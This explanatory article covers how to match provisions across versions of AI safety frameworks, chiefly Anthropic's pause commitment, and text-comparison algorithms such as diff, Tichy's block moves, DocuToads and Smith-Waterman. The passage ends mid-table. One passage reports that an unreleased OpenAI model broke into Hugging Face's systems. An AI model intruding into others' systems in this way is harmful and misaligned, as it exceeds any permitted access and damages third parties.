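# Matching moved, merged and renamed provisions across versions of AI safety frameworks

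## Safety frameworks, their versions and why a plain comparison misleads

A safety framework is a published document that sets out how an AI developer will assess and limit catastrophic risk from its models. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, followed that December with its Preparedness Framework. Both companies did so voluntarily, but California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require developers to publish such frameworks.

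Both companies also call their framework a living document, and Anthropic alone published nine versions in under three years. To check whether a promise from 2023 still stands, a reader has to find it in a later version, which may have a new outline and new names for its parts.

### How a framework works

Most provisions in a safety framework are conditional. If a model can do some dangerous thing, the developer must have certain protections in place. Anthropic (2026), in its post on the third version of its policy, calls these if-then commitments. A category is a kind of risk the framework covers, such as cybersecurity. A threshold is a level of capability that triggers a duty. Developers usually grade capabilities, or the protections that go with them, into tiers with names such as High or ASL-3. The duty is typically a set of safeguards, such as filters that block requests for help with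 weapons or controls against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes version 2 of OpenAI's framework, which tracks three categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two tiers: High, for models that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical, for models that could open new ones. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before it deploys a model that reaches High, and during development as well if the model reaches Critical. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the safeguards and makes recommendations, and OpenAI's leadership decides.

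On September 1, 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the Astra model had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, making it the first model the company had placed at that level. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Weeks earlier, when OpenAI only suspected that Astra had reached the threshold, it paused some of its work on the model. Because a threshold's wording can determine whether a training run stops, it matters whether that wording changes from one version to the next.

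Early versions of Anthropic's policy centred on AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3 required stricter safeguards than ASL-2 and was meant for more capable models, while the higher levels were largely undefined. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) replaces this sequence of levels with a table. Its four rows cover weapons production with known chemical or biological agents, production of novel ones, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research and development. For each threshold, one column lists what Anthropic plans to do as a company and another lists what it recommends to the whole industry. The threshold for known agents is a system that can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use such weapons. For this threshold, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its existing ASL-3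 protections. It recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument that neither use of their products nor theft of their models will make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

Analysts compare two versions of a framework provision by provision. A provision is any separately identifiable statement in the framework, such as a definition, a threshold or a promise. A commitment is a provision in which the developer says what it will do, intends to do or may do. Two consecutive versions form a version pair. The counterpart of a provision in the earlier version is the provision that corresponds to it in the later one, even if the content has changed.

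### The version histories

Anthropic's revisions range from the repair of a footnote to a new document under the old title.

| Version | Effective | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 19, 2023 | First version |
| 2.0 | October 15, 2024 | Introduces Capability Thresholds and Required Safeguards; narrows "ASL" to mean safeguards only; lengthens the interval between full assessments from three months to six |
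| 2.1 | March 31, 2025 | Adds a threshold for help to state weapons programs; splits the threshold for AI research and development in two |
| 2.2 | May 14, 2025 | Amends a footnote on which insiders the ASL-3 security standard covers |
| 3.0 | February 24, 2026 | Comprehensive rewrite |
| 3.1 | April 2, 2026 | Redefines the automated-research threshold; adds that Anthropic may pause development in cases the policy does not list |
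| 3.2 | April 29, 2026 | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a governance body alongside the board, request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | May 26, 2026 | Revises the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons; adjusts the rules for updates on single models |
| 3.4 | July 8, 2026 | Revises the automated-research threshold again; changes who receives unredacted Risk Reports, Anthropic's periodic accounts of its models' dangers |

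Versions 2.2 and 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy are the difficult pair to match. The contents list of *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) runs from industry recommendations through a Frontier Safety Roadmap and Risk Reports to governance, and the ASLs appear only in an appendix note. The Roadmap and the Risk Reports were new requirements.

Developers provide some help through redlines, which mark every insertion and deletion between two versions, and changelogs, which list or describe the developer's revisions. On its policy page, Anthropic posted redlines for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but none for 2.0, 2.1 or 3.0. The footnote change therefore has a redline, but the rewrite in 3.0 does not. A redline of 3.0 may not have been much use, since it would probably have been one long deletion followed by one long insertion. The changelog also has little detail on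 3.0. Anthropic described version 2.0 under eleven headings but version 3.0 in two sentences, one of which points to a blog post.

A developer's summary needs checking even for small revisions. Anthropic describes version 3.1 on its policy page as two minor updates that do not significantly change the substance. But the policy's changelog lists three points for the same revision, and there Anthropic acknowledges that the new definition of the automated-research threshold "involves some substantive changes".

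Anthropic worded that threshold three different ways, in February, April and July 2026. In November it reported in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. To work out whether it would also have met the threshold as worded in February, a reader has to trace the provision through every version since.

No version after 3.4 seems to have appeared by mid-November. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reported on November 12 that the newest dated entry on Anthropic's policy page was the August Risk Report. But the policy's version number no longer reflects every change, because Anthropic revises its Roadmap on a separate schedule. The Roadmap is a companion document, published alongside the framework, that may hold provisions from it. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company completed a goal on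 internal red-teaming (attacking its own safeguards to find weaknesses) and removed it from the Roadmap on October 19, 2026. Version 3.4 still lists that work among the company's plans.

OpenAI's framework has a shorter history. OpenAI published the Beta version of the Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and version 2 on April 15, 2025. Version 2 cut the capability levels to High and Critical and used five criteria to sort risks into tracked categories and less mature "research" categories. It also removed persuasion and renamed the Preparedness Scorecard the Capabilities Report. In May 2026 OpenAI issued a separate Frontier Governance Framework, so a provision missing from one OpenAI document may now appear in another.

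On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* attributes the decision to models approaching or reaching critical thresholds that the framework had treated as hypothetical. The announcement also came after another unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though OpenAI stressed that it was not simply reacting to the breach. In September, OpenAI was still applying the April 2025 text to Astra, and the rewrite had apparently not appeared by early December. OpenAI's November 18 account of its safeguards, *Managing frontier AI risk*, has no heading for a new framework, but this is only weak evidence that none existed.

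Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, wrote that most of the framework dates to December 2023, and Axios reported much the same. But OpenAI had reorganised the categories, levels and reports in April 2025. Both descriptions can be true only if most of the 2025 provisions have counterparts in the December 2023 Beta. Checking this requires matching provisions between the two texts, which can't be done by looking for identical lines.

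### Four invented provisions

A toy case shows why. Suppose a developer has a framework with two headings and four provisions, and revises it like this:

| Old version | New version |
|---|---|
| **1 Testing** | **1 Testing** |
| 1.1 The company will test every new model before release. | 1.1 An Elevated model is one that can help a novice make a weapon. |
| 1.2 A Tier 2 model is one that can help a novice make a weapon. | |
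| **2 Oversight** | **2 Oversight** |
| 2.1 The safety officer will review the test results. | 2.1 The safety officer will review the test results and aims to send them to the board. |
| 2.2 The safety officer will send the test results to the board within 30 days. | 2.2 The company will test every new model before release. |

The duty to test has moved from the first heading to the second. Tier 2 is now called Elevated. The safety officer's two duties have merged into one sentence.

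A line-by-line comparison matches lines only if they are identical and in the same order. Here it matches only the two headings. It reports the other seven lines as four deletions and three insertions, without showing that any of them are related. A reader who assumes each deleted line is a removed provision would conclude that the developer had scrapped its entire framework and written three new rules.

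Removing the section numbers helps only a little. The sentence about testing has moved past the heading "Oversight", so a comparison that keeps both texts in order can match the heading or the sentence, but not both. A word-by-word redline would probably catch the renamed tier, because the two definitions share nearly all their words. Matching by section number is misleading, because it pairs the duty to test models with the definition of a tier.

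A person who reads for meaning would draw up a correspondence table, which lists each old provision beside its counterpart or marks that it has none:

| Old provision | Counterpart | Content | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Test before release | 2.2 | Same | Same |
| 1.2 Definition of Tier 2 | 1.1 | Same, under a new name | None of its own, as a definition |
| 2.1 Review results | 2.1, first half | Same | Same |
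| 2.2 Send results to the board | 2.1, second half | The 30-day deadline is gone | "Will" has become "aims to" |

All three commitments are still there, but one is weaker. The plain comparison showed that change with the same two marks it used for a provision that had only moved. The merger put two old duties into one sentence. The review is unchanged, but the report to the board no longer has a deadline and is less firmly required. Judging the new sentence as a whole would miss this difference.

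### Counterpart, content and force

The columns of that table stand for separate questions, and real frameworks give each of them trouble.

Sometimes the developer says whether an earlier provision has a counterpart, as OpenAI did when it stated that its Capabilities Reports were formerly the Preparedness Scorecard. The answer is less clear for persuasion, a risk that OpenAI said in 2025 it would handle outside the framework, through its Model Spec (a document on how its models should behave), limits on political campaigning with its tools, and investigations of misuse. An analyst who searches only the framework will find no counterpart, but one who also reads the Model Spec may find a full or partial one. A removal therefore means that the earlier provision has no counterpart anywhere the analyst has agreed to look. In a move, the provision changes place inside the framework and remains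 a commitment, like the testing duty in the example, whereas in a relocation it leaves the framework's commitments for a recommendations section or another document.

A provision's content can change even when its counterpart in the new version is obvious and the verb is still "will". Until July 2026, Anthropic's policy required the company to share fully unredacted Risk Reports with all staff who held regular clearance. Version 3.4 requires it to share them with at least 200 employees, and the other cleared staff receive minimally redacted copies.

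A standard can remain in a framework, in demanding language, but bind the company less than it did before. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opens by describing the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. Since version 3.0, Anthropic has separated its own plans from its more ambitious recommendations for the industry, and it says of those recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." It still commits to delaying development in certain situations, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model.

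Plain comparison can also miss changes in meaning. If a developer moved a sentence word for word from its commitments to its recommendations, a search for identical text would find a perfect match, even though the sentence was no longer a commitment. Changing a definition can have a similar effect. In 2024 Anthropic narrowed the term "ASL" to cover safeguards and no longer models, so any sentence that used the term could change in meaning while its wording stayed the same.

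A change is material here if it alters what a commitment requires, of whom, when, how strongly or with what consequence. The 200-employee rule is a material change, while the typo corrections in the same revision are not.

An analyst has to find a provision's counterpart in the later version before judging whether its content or force has changed. The match should not depend on whether the later provision demands as much as the old one did. Otherwise, every weakened commitment would be counted as a removal, and every surviving commitment would appear not to have been weakened.

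## What makes a later provision the counterpart of an earlier one

A later provision is the counterpart of an earlier one if it settles the same question about what the developer does, even if the answer has changed. In the toy framework above, one provision settled whether the board sees the test results, and how soon. Suppose the developer now writes only that the safety officer "may" send the results to the board. That is a very weak promise, but the new provision is still the counterpart, because a reader has to look there to learn what the board now gets.

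Zhu (2026) uses a similar rule in *Silent Revision*, a study of how AI developers revise their frameworks. For Zhu, the counterpart is the passage that governs the same category and the same object, even if the developer has renumbered, reworded or moved it.

Neither definition specifies how broad the question should be. "Who outside the safety team learns of bad results?" is broader than "What does the board receive?", so more provisions will count as counterparts under it. Analysts disagree about whether Anthropic dropped its promise to pause or only weakened it, and the answer depends mostly on how broad the question is.

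### The five elements of a commitment

A commitment is easier to trace once an analyst has broken it into five elements:

- **Actor:** who has to act.
- **Trigger:** the condition or date that brings the duty into play.
- **Duty:** what the actor has to do, and until when.
- **Object:** the thing the actor does it to, such as a model or a report.
- **Force:** how firmly the developer promises, from "will" down to "may".

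In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic promised that in some cases "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard". That standard protects model weights from theft by groups such as criminals, terrorists and corporate spies. The actor is Anthropic, the object is the training of a model, and the force is "will". The trigger is that a model in training has become at least as capable as another model that needs the standard, and the standard is not yet in place. The duty is to pause until Anthropic has met the standard and established that it is enough for the new model.

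Developers can change any of these elements without breaking the match. Microsoft used to promise a discussion of how to improve its framework every six months, and Zhu records that it now promises one at least every twelve months, which changes only the trigger. Meta changed its response to a high-risk model from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". This nearly reverses the duty, but both versions specify what Meta does with a high-risk model. OpenAI's promise in the Beta to keep enabling outside research and government access has become a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation, so the provision has mainly become less binding.

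Listing the elements shows what has changed between two matched provisions. It doesn't settle whether they match in the first place.

### Wording, place and function

Two provisions may match if they share wording, appear in the same place or under the same heading, or serve the same purpose. Any of these signs can mislead if used alone.

Shared wording is an unreliable sign that two provisions are counterparts. In version 1.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic (2023) committed to pause training before a model's capabilities outran the measures for containing it. A search of version 2.0 for "pausing training" finds a provision in which Anthropic promises to develop procedures for various incidents, including pausing training, and to run exercises. This is a duty to prepare for a pause, and the duty to carry one out is elsewhere. A search can also miss a match. In version 3.0 Anthropic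 promises to "delay" development in some situations, not to "pause" it. The word "paused" does appear in the introduction, but in a sentence about how one developer's pause could leave the world less safe.

Matching provisions by their position works well when the outline doesn't change. The duty to pause training is in section 6.2 of both version 2.0 and version 2.2, under the same label. But Appendix A is a glossary in version 2.2 and a set of commitments about competitors in version 3.0. Labels can mislead too. Anthropic put the duty to pause under "Monitoring pretraining", so an analyst matching by label might pair it with a plan in version 3.0 to log all critical AI development work and have AI systems search the logs for problems, which is a form of monitoring but doesn't oblige anyone to stop training.

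Function comes closest to what "counterpart" means, but it can be described too broadly. Every provision in a safety framework is there to keep catastrophic risk down, so under that description they all match. Even a narrower description can match provisions that differ in important ways. One purpose of Anthropic's old pause was to push the company to finish its safeguards in time. Anthropic hopes its new Frontier Safety Roadmap will do the same, and describes it as the kind of "forcing function" that made earlier versions of the policy a success. By that description, the Roadmap is the counterpart of the pause. Yet Anthropic also states that the Roadmap's goals are not hard commitments, and missing one would not stop a training run.

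Analysts should use wording and location to find candidate counterparts, and function to decide whether they match. They should write down the question the old provision answers before reading the new text, because it is easy to settle on a question that the new text happens to answer. The question should be broad enough that a much weaker provision could still answer it, but narrow enough that a developer could leave it unanswered. "How does the company keep risk low?" is too broad, because any framework would answer it.

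### One, several or none

In the simplest case, one old provision has one counterpart. Versions 2.2 and 3.0 both contain a promise to maintain the position of Responsible Scaling Officer, the person in charge of carrying out the policy, so these two provisions are easy to pair.

A developer can also divide one provision into several, as Anthropic did with its pause commitment in version 2.0. The analyst must then compare the old provision with all its counterparts together. When several old provisions share one counterpart, each needs its own comparison, as the safety officer's two duties did. Version 2.2 required a Capability Report on what a model could do and a Safeguards Report on the protections around it, and the Risk Report in version 3.0 covers both subjects.

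Some provisions have no counterpart. In version 2.2 Anthropic promised to maintain a list of capabilities that might turn out to need stronger safeguards, with cyber operations as the only entry. Zhu found nothing in version 3.0 that corresponds to this promise. Conversely, the Roadmap is a new provision with no earlier counterpart.

A single provision can involve more than one of these relations. If a developer used to promise a report to the board and to the public, and now promises one only to the board, only the promise to the board has a counterpart. One row in the correspondence table can't record that properly, so the analyst should split the row in two.

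### Why matches do not add up along a chain

Anthropic's policy has many versions, and tracing a provision from each one to the next may not lead to the counterpart of the original provision. The invented sequence below shows how this can happen.

| Version | Provision | Element changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The company will pause training if its security falls short. | |
| 2 | The company will restrict training if its security falls short. | Duty |
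| 3 | The company will restrict access to its models if its security falls short. | Object |
| 4 | The company will restrict access to its models when a contractor leaves. | Trigger |

Suppose an analyst counts two provisions as a match if at least four of the five elements are the same. Every version then matches the next, but versions 1 and 3 share only three elements, and versions 1 and 4 share only two, the actor and the force. The analyst never records a removal, even though a promise to halt training has turned into routine account management.

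Matching is not transitive, so A can match B and B can match C without A matching C. Adjusting the pass mark doesn't fix this, because as long as the rule allows even one element to change per step, five steps are enough to replace all five elements.

The chain of matches drifts from the original provision because the analyst takes a new question from each version. Versions 1 and 3 both specify what the company does when its security falls short, and versions 3 and 4 both specify when it restricts access to its models, but no useful question applies to all four versions. If the analyst keeps the question from version 1 ("when does the company stop or limit training?"), versions 3 and 4 clearly contain no answer. To find out whether a promise from 2023 still stands, an analyst therefore has to compare the 2023 text directly with the current one. The intermediate matches are still worth recording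 because they show when each change was made.

### Anthropic's pause commitment from 2023 to 2026

Version 1.0 stated the promise to pause several times. In the main statement, Anthropic committed to pause scaling, or hold back the release of new models, "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with its rules for the relevant AI Safety Level. It repeated the promise for training alone in a list of initial commitments, and then set out a procedure. Anthropic would test its models every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training effort that also counts improvements in method. If a test gave a warning and the protections for the next level weren't ready, the company would pause training and check whether the test had been too cautious. If so, it would write new tests and update the policy before resuming. If not, it would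 not resume until it had defined the next level and put the containment measures in place. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

Anthropic foresaw loosening these rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, but not because of ordinary competition. It added in a footnote that a catastrophic risk from other companies' language models would not make the same risk acceptable in its own. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's interest in such policies, called the pause perhaps the "most notable aspect" of a policy the company was adopting unilaterally.

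In version 2.0 Anthropic split the promise into three provisions. If a model needs ASL-3 safeguards that the company can't put in place immediately, the company will "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". Under the first provision, it may begin with interim measures that give the same assurance but are quicker to set up, such as blocking some of the model's responses or storing the weights on an isolated network. Under the second, if those measures aren't adequate, it will withdraw the model from use or delete the weights. The third requires it to pause training comparable or more capable models, though a footnote allows training to continue once the security standard is in place, even if the deployment safeguards are not.

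Another footnote in version 2.0 gave Anthropic much more latitude to respond to competitors. Anthropic might lower its own requirements if a competitor passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. It would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. None of the eleven headings in the changelog covers the change to the pause. Anthropic says in the changelog's opening paragraph that it is maintaining its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

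Zhu pairs the main statement in version 1.0 with the promise to "act promptly" and the interim measures, and codes the commitment as weakened. That verdict seems fair, but the pairing omits the duty to pause training, which comes only two paragraphs later. An analyst who looked only at this pairing would overestimate how much had been removed.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) also opens with the "not to train or deploy" language, and the pause clause in version 2.2 is word for word the same as in version 2.0. The clause's effect still changed slightly, because the pause ends when the ASL-3 standard is met, and version 2.2 narrowed the set of insiders that standard has to guard against.

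When Anthropic rewrote its framework as version 3.0, it put its remaining duties to delay in the appendix on competitors. One of them applies when Anthropic is in the lead, meaning it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. A highly capable model is one that could fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields that matter for international security. For now, Anthropic's test is whether the model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. When Anthropic is in the lead, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and "will delay AI development and deployment as needed to achieve this".

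| Element | Version 1.0, main statement | Version 2.2, pause clause | Version 3.0, lead clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Trigger | Scaling outruns Anthropic's ability to follow the safety procedures for the relevant level | A model in training matches one that needs ASL-3 security, and that security is not in place | Anthropic leads with a highly capable model and lacks a strong argument that the risk is contained |
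| Duty | Pause or delay | Pause until the security is in place and sufficient | Delay until Anthropic has the argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Object | Scaling, and deployment of new models | Training | AI development and deployment |
| Force | "Commit to" | "Will" | "Will" |

Matching provisions through a chain of versions can miss a counterpart as well as produce a false one. The provisions in versions 1.0 and 3.0 cover development and deployment in general, while the one in version 2.2 covers only training and only one security standard. An analyst who worked pair by pair, and asked only what happens when ASL-3 security is missing, could conclude that version 3.0 has no counterpart. Comparing version 1.0 directly with version 3.0 would reopen the question.

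### Dropped or weakened?

Williams and Freund of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, write in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that Anthropic "dropped its pause commitment". By contrast, Zhu pairs the pause clause in version 2.2 with the lead clause in version 3.0 and codes the commitment as weakened, so in Zhu's coding it has a counterpart.

Neither side has missed a passage. Williams and Freund mention that under the new policy Anthropic will adopt stronger protections if it has a clear lead. They start from the public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate measures, which they read as implying a pause, while Zhu starts from the training clause. The public commitment is broader than the training clause, so it should be easier to match with the clause about a clear lead.

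Williams and Freund differ from Zhu over which question the old promise settled. For Williams and Freund, it was roughly what Anthropic will do if it can't keep the risk acceptable, whatever its competitors are doing. Version 3.0 leaves that open. They point out that it is now unclear whether Anthropic would pause even if it failed to provide the protections it still promises unilaterally. Zhu's pairing fits the broader question of when Anthropic will hold back its own development because its protections fall short. The lead clause still provides an answer to that, though a much more limited one than before. Zhu's notes contain both descriptions, since the entry coded as weakened also includes the remark that "removal of the unilateral pause is the announced change".

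Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0, describes the change similarly. Williams and Freund quote him as calling the "move away from implied unilateral commitments" to pause as needed the biggest change in the new policy. They also report his view that the highest level of security for model weights, Security Level 5 on a scale from the research institute RAND, is not currently possible. If so, a promise to pause until a company reached that level could mean a very long pause. Anthropic also justified the change by saying that a careful developer that stopped alone would let less careful ones take the lead, and that the old rules gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold.

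The word "implied" is open to dispute. It fits the main statement in version 1.0, where Anthropic wrote that following its safety levels "implies that we commit to pause", but it fits the list of initial commitments less well, because there Anthropic simply committed to pause training. Williams and Freund note that people still disagree about how strong the promise ever was. Either way, Karnofsky identifies the unilateral part as what was removed, but his account does not settle whether a pause that depends on competitors is the same commitment in a reduced form.

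The argument for a narrow reading is that a promise to stop is most valuable when the developer has the most to lose by stopping, which for an AI developer is when rivals are close behind. The lead clause applies only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead, so in a tight race with poor safeguards it doesn't require the pause that the old promise did. Anthropic could have kept the old promise and added the lead clause without contradicting itself, which suggests that the new clause did not replace the old one. Recording it as the counterpart would lead readers to think that the pause survives in some form, when it no longer applies in the situation they were worried about.

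On the broad reading, the lead clause is the old promise with a condition attached. A condition weakens a promise but doesn't change what it is about, so an analyst who rejects the match because the new clause requires too little is judging strength rather than correspondence. Williams and Freund observe that Anthropic's earlier commitments were already all conditional in principle, because of the footnote about competitors. Under the old policy, the company started from strong protections and could relax them if others fell short, whereas it now starts from weaker ones and strengthens them if others do or if it is clearly ahead. Readers who want to know when Anthropic will now hold back a model also need to find the appendix on competitors, and a table that gave "none" as the counterpart would lead them to believe that no such duty exists.

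That last argument works against some versions of the narrow reading but not all, because the situations a promise covers are part of its subject as well as its strength. A reading can still be too narrow, though. Taken literally, the clause in version 2.2 concerned ASL-3 security, and Anthropic already had ASL-3 protections in place when it published version 3.0. By then the clause had little effect, apart from requiring that the standard be sufficient for the model, and nobody would have called its loss the biggest change in the policy. People cared about the general promise to stop when protections fall short, so the question is what happened to that promise.

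When the question is defined that way, the old promise has a counterpart in some situations but not in others, so its row in the correspondence table needs to be split.

| Situation in which protections fall short | Counterpart in version 3.0 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead with a highly capable model | Delay until it has a strong safety argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
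| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can show that the risk is contained | Delay until Anthropic matches their overall risk reduction |
| Such competitors exist, and Anthropic lacks that evidence for at least one | None |
| The model is dangerous but not highly capable | None; Anthropic promises to maintain its ASL-3 protections but not to pause if they fail |

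The old promise was weakened in the first two rows and dropped in the other two. The third row matters most because it describes the race that Anthropic gives as its reason for the change. The promise had also been least firm there since 2024, when the footnote in version 2.0 first allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements if a competitor went ahead without equivalent safeguards.

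## How algorithms find moved and reused text

Tracing a whole framework by hand is slow. Zhu traced 69 commitments from version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy into version 3.0. If the later text had 100 sentences, comparing each commitment with every sentence would mean checking 6,900 pairs. Software can pick out the pairs worth reading, but the results depend on what it counts as a match.

### Why a diff cannot show a move

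Diff is the standard program for comparing two versions of a file. *An Algorithm for Differential File Comparison*, by its designers Hunt and McIlroy (1976), describes three operations for appending, deleting and changing lines, but none for moving them.

Diff finds the longest common subsequence of the two files, which is the longest list of lines that occur in both in the same order, though not necessarily next to each other. It reports everything else as a change. Let P(i, j) be the length of the longest common subsequence of the first i old lines and the first j new lines. P is 0 when i or j is 0, and otherwise

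$$P(i,j)=\begin{cases}1+P(i-1,\,j-1) & \text{if old line } i \text{ equals new line } j\\ \max\{P(i-1,\,j),\;P(i,\,j-1)\} & \text{if not}\end{cases}$$

For example, suppose a framework has three lines in this order: T, a duty to test models; O, the heading "Oversight"; and R, a duty to review the results. The developer then moves T to the end, making the new order O, R, T. The formula gives the values in this table, with old lines down the side and new lines across the top.

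| | O | R | T |
|---|---|---|---|
| **T** | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **O** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **R** | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The bottom right cell gives the answer, 2, for the subsequence O, R. The 1 in the top right corner shows that T has a perfect match. Diff can't use that match because T has moved past O and R, so it reports T as one deletion and one insertion.

When two blocks of text switch order, diff matches as many lines as it can, so it reports the smaller block as changed, whichever one the developer moved. If a developer moves a ten-line section above a three-line section, diff marks the three lines as deleted and reinserted and the ten lines as unchanged.

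### Matching blocks wherever they stand

*A technique for isolating differences between files* (Heckel, 1978) proposed a method that doesn't depend on order. *A File Difference Program* (Van Wyk and Lindsay, 1989) explains how it works. The program first pairs every line that occurs exactly once in each file, wherever the two copies appear. It then pairs identical lines next to those already paired, even if the same lines also occur elsewhere. Neighbouring pairs form blocks, and a block that has changed its place relative to the others is a move. Lindsay's program prints such a block under the words "MOVED TO BEFORE" and a line number. In the three-line example every line is unique, so the method pairs all three and identifies T as moved.

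The method needs unique lines to start from. *The String-to-String Correction Problem with Block Moves* (Tichy, 1983) gives the example of aabb becoming bbaa, where each letter stands for a line. No line is unique, so the method finds nothing in common, even though the two halves have only swapped places.

Tichy's own algorithm works without unique lines. It starts at the beginning of the new text and looks for the longest passage there that also occurs anywhere in the old text. It records that passage as a block, skips past it and repeats the search from the next symbol. If a symbol doesn't occur in the old text at all, the algorithm marks it as added and moves on. Suppose the old text is uvwuvwxy and the new text is zuvwxwu:

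1. The old text has no z, so z is an addition.
2. The longest match from the next position is uvwx, which starts at the fourth letter of the old text.
3. The remaining letters, wu, start at the third letter of the old text.

The result is one addition and two blocks. Tichy proved that this procedure always covers the shared text with the fewest possible blocks. Because it takes the longest available block each time, no other division can get further through the new text with the same number of blocks. Two methods that are more obvious can produce three blocks where two would do. One runs diff repeatedly on whatever is left over, and the other always takes the longest shared passage in the whole text first.

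Several blocks can also come from the same passage in the old text. If abc becomes abcabc, Tichy's algorithm records two copies, so an analyst can see that a developer has repeated a provision. But the algorithm only traces each part of the new text back to the old. To find removals, the analyst has to look for old text that no block uses, or run the comparison in the other direction.

Tichy tested the method on 1,400 pairs of successive file revisions, mostly program code, and found that it saved little storage compared with diff. He concluded that moves and duplicated lines were too rare in code to matter much. They matter more in a safety framework, where a developer may reorder whole sections in one revision.

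Both methods match only exact copies, so when they compare whole lines or sentences, one changed word prevents a match. Comparing single words instead produces many meaningless moves, because words like "the" and "will" match throughout the document.

### DocuToads: counting amendments in moved text

*Tracking Amendments to Legislation and Other Political Texts* (Hermansson and Cross, 2016) introduces DocuToads, a program that detects moved text in legislation. It extends the Levenshtein distance, which counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. Like diff, the Levenshtein distance has no operation for a move, so it counts a moved 100-word paragraph as 100 deletions and 100 insertions, while DocuToads counts it as one move.

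The program makes a grid with a row for each word of one text and a column for each word of the other. A cell holds 0 if its two words differ. If they are the same, it holds one more than the cell diagonally above and to the left. A shared passage of six words therefore appears as the numbers 1 to 6 along a diagonal, and a passage that has moved appears as a diagonal shifted sideways. DocuToads then traces a path back through the grid, choosing the cheapest permitted step each time:

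| Step | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Leave a word unchanged | 0 |
| Move a passage | 1 |
| Substitute a word | 1 |
| Add or delete a word | 2 |
| Any other step | 3 |

Hermansson and Cross require a move to be at least five words long, so that stray common words don't count. They also let each word match only one word in the other text, because they assume legislators have little reason to copy a passage and keep both copies. That assumption is less reliable for AI safety frameworks, which may repeat a promise, as version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy did with its promise to pause.

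Hermansson and Cross compared DocuToads with earlier researchers' hand coding of 20 European Union laws. Each law had three versions, which gave 60 pairs of texts and 525 amendments. The DocuToads score accounted for 84% of the variation in the number of amendments the coders found in each pair, while the Levenshtein distance accounted for 73%. For single articles, the figures were 76% and 70%. The gap came mainly from texts with large moves. Between two versions of the 1998 act on the Socrates education programme, DocuToads counted 396 edits and the Levenshtein method counted 1,768, because drafters had moved a list from one article to another and reshuffled other passages.

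These figures show that the program estimates the amount of amendment well, but not that it pairs the right provisions. The amount of change can also be a poor guide to its importance. Hermansson and Cross examined the 100 articles where the program and the coders disagreed most. In 31 of them, the coders had counted a small change in wording as an amendment. Hermansson and Cross warn that a negation or an altered number can change a law a great deal with very little editing. But in 15 other articles, the program caught substantive changes that the coders had missed.

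In a second test, on 66 German bills, Hermansson and Cross counted an article as amended only if it had more than 25 edits, the threshold they chose because it best matched the hand coding. At that threshold, an article whose only change was from "will" to "may" would not count as amended.

Hermansson and Cross recommend the method for redrafted texts rather than rewritten ones. By that standard, it suits Anthropic's small revisions, most of which already have a redline, better than the rewrite in version 3.0.

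### Local alignment

A provision may survive as a few altered sentences inside a much longer new section. Comparing the old and new sections as wholes would give a low score because most of the surrounding text is different. Local alignment finds the best-matching stretch within each text and ignores the rest. The usual method is the Smith-Waterman algorithm, published in 1981 for comparing genetic sequences.

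The algorithm awards points for matching words and deducts points for mismatches and gaps. In this simple version, a match earns 2 points, and a mismatch or a skipped word costs 1. H(i, j) is the score of the best alignment that ends at word i of the old clause and word j of the new one:

$$H(i,j)=\max\begin{cases}0\\ H(i-1,\,j-1)+s(i,j)\\ H(i-1,\,j)-1\\ H(i,\,j-1)-1\end{cases}$$

Here s(i, j) is 2 if the words are the same and −1 if they differ, and H is 0 along the outer edges. The 0 inside the formula makes the alignment local. Whenever a run of mismatches would push the score below zero, the algorithm resets it to 0 and can start a new alignment.

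Suppose the old clause is "will send results to the board" and the new one is "may send test results to the board yearly". The table shows every score, with the best alignment in bold.

| | may | send | test | results | to | the | board | yearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **will** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
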